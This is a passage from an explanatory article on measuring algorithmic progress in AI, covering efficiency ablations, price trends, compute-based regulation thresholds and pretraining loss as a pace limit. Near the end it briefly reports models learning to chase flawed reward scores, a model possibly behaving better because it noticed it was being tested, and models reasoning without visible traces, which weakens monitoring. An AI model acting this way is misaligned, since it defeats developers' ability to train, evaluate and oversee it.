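Unlike published results, experiments can change one component and hold everything else fixed. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component at a time in a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how many times as much compute the model needed to reach the same pretraining loss. This factor is the component's compute-equivalent gain.

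The largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold, came from normalising signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it. AdamW, a method for adjusting the network's weights, improved efficiency 1.67-fold over plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding word positions improved it 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Different learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

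The gains from individual changes also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four changes made since 2017 gives a predicted gain of 3.55-fold, but reversing all four together reduced efficiency by only 1.33-fold. Adding the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time) to Transformers gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold and a measured one of 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run far worse there than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part exaggerates its contribution.

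The experiments did not cover three other improvements, for which the researchers used published estimates: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which activate only part of the network for each piece of text), 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Together with the tested improvements, these give a total gain of about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold implied by the 2024 study's rate.

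Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. To look for them, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each. They subtracted 1.9 from the pretraining loss, as an estimate of the error that no model can remove. For training compute C, the remaining loss was:

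LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer without the post-2017 changes: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its measured advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, even though the two methods stay the same. At 10^16 operations, the Transformer's remaining loss is about 2.82, which an LSTM would need about 1.4 × 10^17 operations to match, a 14-fold gain. At 10^22 operations, the Transformer's remaining loss is 0.83, which an LSTM would need about 1.3 × 10^25 operations to match, a 1,300-fold gain.

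The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI favoured larger models, while DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the later advice reduces the compute needed 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023 models. They derived this figure from published formulas, and it is unclear how many developers had ever followed the earlier advice.

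Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, all the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold and the rebalancing 3.7-fold, which together make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times larger than the total, and the gap widens when both cover the same period. Halving the required compute every eight months, the 2024 rate, gives 22,000-fold after 9.6 years, but the 3,360-fold gain covers eleven years, over which that rate would give about 93,000-fold.

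The estimate's weak point is how far it extrapolates. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and 2023 compute budgets were on the order of 100,000 times larger than the biggest of these runs. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors in the exponents. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10^16 operations, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold respectively. Researchers have also studied the scaling of LSTMs much less than that of Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better tuning might narrow the gap between the two. Their small-scale result is more reliable because it depends much less on extrapolation. At 10^16 operations, they put total algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's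 law would give in ten years.

### How the reference model changes the rate

If gains depend on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. A developer who trains the same kind of Transformer every year, with more compute but no new ideas, will show a growing efficiency advantage over LSTMs, because the gap between the two architectures' scaling curves widens with compute. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency advantage grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2-fold when measured against ordinary Transformers.

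This matters for predictions about what would happen if compute stopped growing, including models of self-accelerating AI research, because part of the measured progress would then disappear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but thinks the effect is small for developers who compare each new model with their own recent methods.

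In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the measured gain is about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could test its 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that result, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

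The curves from Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this correction is a realistic size. When compute triples, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grows by a factor of about 1.4, close to the ratio between Davidson's two results. Over a ten-million-fold increase in compute, roughly the increase during the period of the 2024 study, the same advantage grows about 200-fold. Frequent comparisons therefore avoid most of the distortion of a comparison with a decade-old baseline. Still, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year lowers the exponential growth rate by about a quarter. Davidson is also guessing at how companies make these measurements, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

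### The price of a benchmark score

Figures for the falling price of AI can be mistaken for estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Roodman (September 2026) reported for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for less.

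The price of using a model reflects the cost of running it, not of training it. Training a small model for longer can make it cheaper to run but more expensive to create. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between providers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better algorithms reduced the price about 3-fold a year.

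The price trend depends on whether one measures the price per unit of text or per completed task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more text per task and this outweighed the lower price per unit of text. The Qwen pair shows the same effect, since the newer model took a tenth of the compute to train but costs more to run on the same questions.

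## How policymakers, forecasters and developers use the measure

In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, Hernandez said he hoped such measurements would give people who disagree about AI a shared starting point. He thought these people often talked past each other, because some argued from what AI might do in future while others considered speculation unscientific and discussed only what it could already do. A measured trend is useful to both groups because it describes the present and can be extended into the future.

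### Extending the line

Hernandez found forecasts by panels of skilled forecasters compelling, but thought most people would accept a trend line more readily. His method is to assume the line continues and ask what would stop it. He also advised people to say beforehand what would change their minds. Someone who believes AI progress is fast should describe what slow progress would look like in five years, and someone who believes it is slow should do the opposite. Otherwise, he warned, people tend to decide afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

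The 2020 paper treats efficiency gains of only twofold every five years as a sign of a slowdown. In an interview, Hernandez said that if the gain since 2012 had been that small, forecasters could have treated algorithms as a minor detail. The measured gain was 25-fold by 2018, and it multiplies with the growth in compute, so he concluded that a forecast needs to include both algorithmic efficiency and compute.

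He also said the best argument that progress is slow is that researchers mostly measure it on problems that aren't the most important ones. One of his examples was how much practice a system needs. Game-playing programs often played thousands of human lifetimes' worth of games to reach a professional level. We learn little about progress on that problem by counting the operations needed to match AlexNet on a fixed set of photographs.

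In Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023), Hernandez showed how he used the trends to forecast. For 2012 to 2018, he multiplied a roughly 40,000-fold increase from spending by 8 for better chips and 44 for better algorithms. The factor of 44 covers progress through 2019, and Hernandez and Brown (2020) had used 25 for 2012 to 2018. He also estimated that GPT-3 had 300 to 600 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. If the growth rates held, he expected a comparable jump about every two years.

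He thought spending would slow first, since training runs would soon cost tens of billions of dollars. He expected algorithmic progress to end eventually too, because sustaining it takes exponentially more scientists and engineers, and the supply of very talented people is limited. He also said that his estimate of a 16-month doubling time was probably too long, and mentioned later work on images that found 9 to 12 months.

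This kind of forecast is weakest at its last step, predicting what a model can do from its effective compute. Hernandez accepted that this is hard, saying that averages over many benchmarks rise smoothly with scale but individual abilities are much less predictable.

### What governments could do with it

Hernandez said that his team at OpenAI produced examples of measuring AI progress, hoping that governments would start tracking some of the same trends themselves, although he doubted that they could easily do the more technical work.

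His most definite policy recommendation was that governments should give academics large amounts of compute. He based it on the growth of training compute, not on the efficiency result. As the largest company experiments grew, academics could no longer check them, which he compared to having all particle accelerators privately owned. Efficiency gains help academics a little, because old results take less compute to reproduce, but compute in the largest runs was growing far faster than efficiency.

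Hernandez also thought people could trust the efficiency figure partly because nobody was trying to improve it. He had in mind Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people do try to improve such a number, much of the rapid gain came from existing techniques.

OpenAI's public tracker invited researchers to submit new records, with their calculations, for two levels of accuracy on ImageNet and two levels of translation quality. According to an index from January 2025, the tracker's repository was last changed on 1 June 2020, seven weeks after OpenAI created it. The newest entry is still EfficientNet, from 2019. Later estimates use other tasks and methods, so no single public series runs from 2012 to the present.

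### Rules that depend on training compute

The rate of efficiency progress matters most directly for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Regulators can apply this threshold before anyone tests the model, because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use. But as methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing it.

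Suppose that a worrying capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the time until 10^25 operations are enough is:

years = ln(10) / ln(g)

| Rate of efficiency progress | Gain per year | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years |
| Language models up to 2023 | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
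| Epoch AI's main estimate from benchmark scores | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| LessWrong estimate for catching up with an existing model | 20-fold | 9 months |

The last row may be the most relevant to a regulator worried about imitators, but it is among the least certain. The calculation assumes that the average rate applies to this capability, and the estimates in the table have wide ranges.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold lower threshold would keep capabilities that take 10^26 operations today within the rules for nine months to 4.4 years, depending on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Legislators would then have to lower it again. They can't set it very low at the start, because it would then also cover many ordinary models.

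### Evidence from inside a developer

In December 2026 Anthropic gave some evidence that this is already happening. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

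Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The two claims are compatible because developers use large amounts of compute to discover methods that reduce the compute needed for the final run. The 2020 study left out the compute used for discovery because it counted only final training runs, and a threshold that applies to a single run leaves it out too.

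The disclosure also affects the estimates from published models, which depend on outside guesses about training compute. If those guesses are too high by a larger factor for recent models than for older ones, algorithmic progress has been faster than the studies found, but if the factor is the same for both, the rate doesn't change. Kaplan's upper limit of 10^26 doesn't show which is the case.

### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

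Kaplan was replying to Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss to pace AI development, deliberately slowing it where safety work has not kept up. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

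Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this example. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

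A limit on loss covers efficiency gains that a limit on compute misses, because loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when it uses better methods. Tenobrus, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), prefers a limit on loss for this reason. Pachocki also argues that loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

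OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own internal code. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

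The curve can't show that algorithmic progress sped up sevenfold, because more compute would also lower the loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, raised the possibility that the models were trained on more code, which would lower the loss too, since OpenAI measured it on code. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that this makes little difference among models with public weights, whose scores on code, web pages and other text moved closely together. That somewhat eases Ord's concern, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's own models or its private code. Improvement in scores on broad capability tests did not speed up nearly as much over the same months.

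Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. 机器之心 gives these figures from his comparison, in which the capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
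|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, in Anthropic's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The true effect could be smaller, because developers under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training. Ivanov points out that halving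 the speed may still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

The second drawback, which Hernandez raised in 2020, is that a company has a reason to make its loss look worse once loss determines what it may build. It could change how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or train partly towards a different objective, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company loses almost nothing by raising it. Hiding a high capability score is harder, since the company must either sell a worse product or lie about the score.

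Kaplan's last objection is that a cap would push companies towards small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. An error in how one training task awards points can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing what its developers want, and Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better because of that.

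An opposing argument draws on OpenAI's finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which removes one of the main ways of monitoring them. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretrained models to be better monitors too. He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and tracking it alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

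### What outsiders cannot check

Loss figures from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the two models score similarly on Anthropic's capability index, at 179.4 and 176.4. The index scores are not fully comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the form available to the public. Mowshowitz notes that loss depends on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces. OpenAI changed its splitting method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published curve corrects for this.

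Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, because OpenAI's test text is private code. To turn either company's curve into a rate of algorithmic progress, they would need the training compute and loss of each model, and preferably a few runs of older methods at the newer scale. Hernandez and Brown could make this kind of comparison in 2020 because the photographs, the network designs and most of the code were public. Only the developers have the equivalent information for today's leading models.

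Both companies have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators could check the figures on compute and loss without publishing them. It is less clear whether they could also publish an efficiency rate, because competitors would learn from it how far ahead a company is. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss curve has the same drawback.

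### Whether AI research would speed itself up

The missing rate matters a great deal for forecasting whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff. AI systems already do part of AI research. If they improve the methods for building AI, and the improved systems then do the research faster, progress might keep accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (GovAI, October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli models research as a set of tasks to find out when this would happen.

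His model includes two kinds of progress. More capable systems can take over a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient ones get more research out of each unit of compute on the tasks they already do. Acceleration sustains itself only if both kinds of progress are fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. Very efficient systems would still have to wait for people to finish the tasks that only people can do, and systems that could do every task would still run short of compute if they used it inefficiently.

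Tadepalli then estimates both rates from recent data. Capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is close to the minimum the model requires. He ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and the acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of runs. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other input. He concludes that forecasters need better data on efficiency in frontier models.

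His "efficiency" is the research output from a unit of compute. This is broader than the training compute needed to reach a fixed score, so the estimates from earlier studies don't translate into it directly. The scenario also holds compute constant, so any historical gains that depended on growing compute would disappear. Efficiency is so close to the minimum that even a correction as small as the one in Davidson's example could change the forecast.
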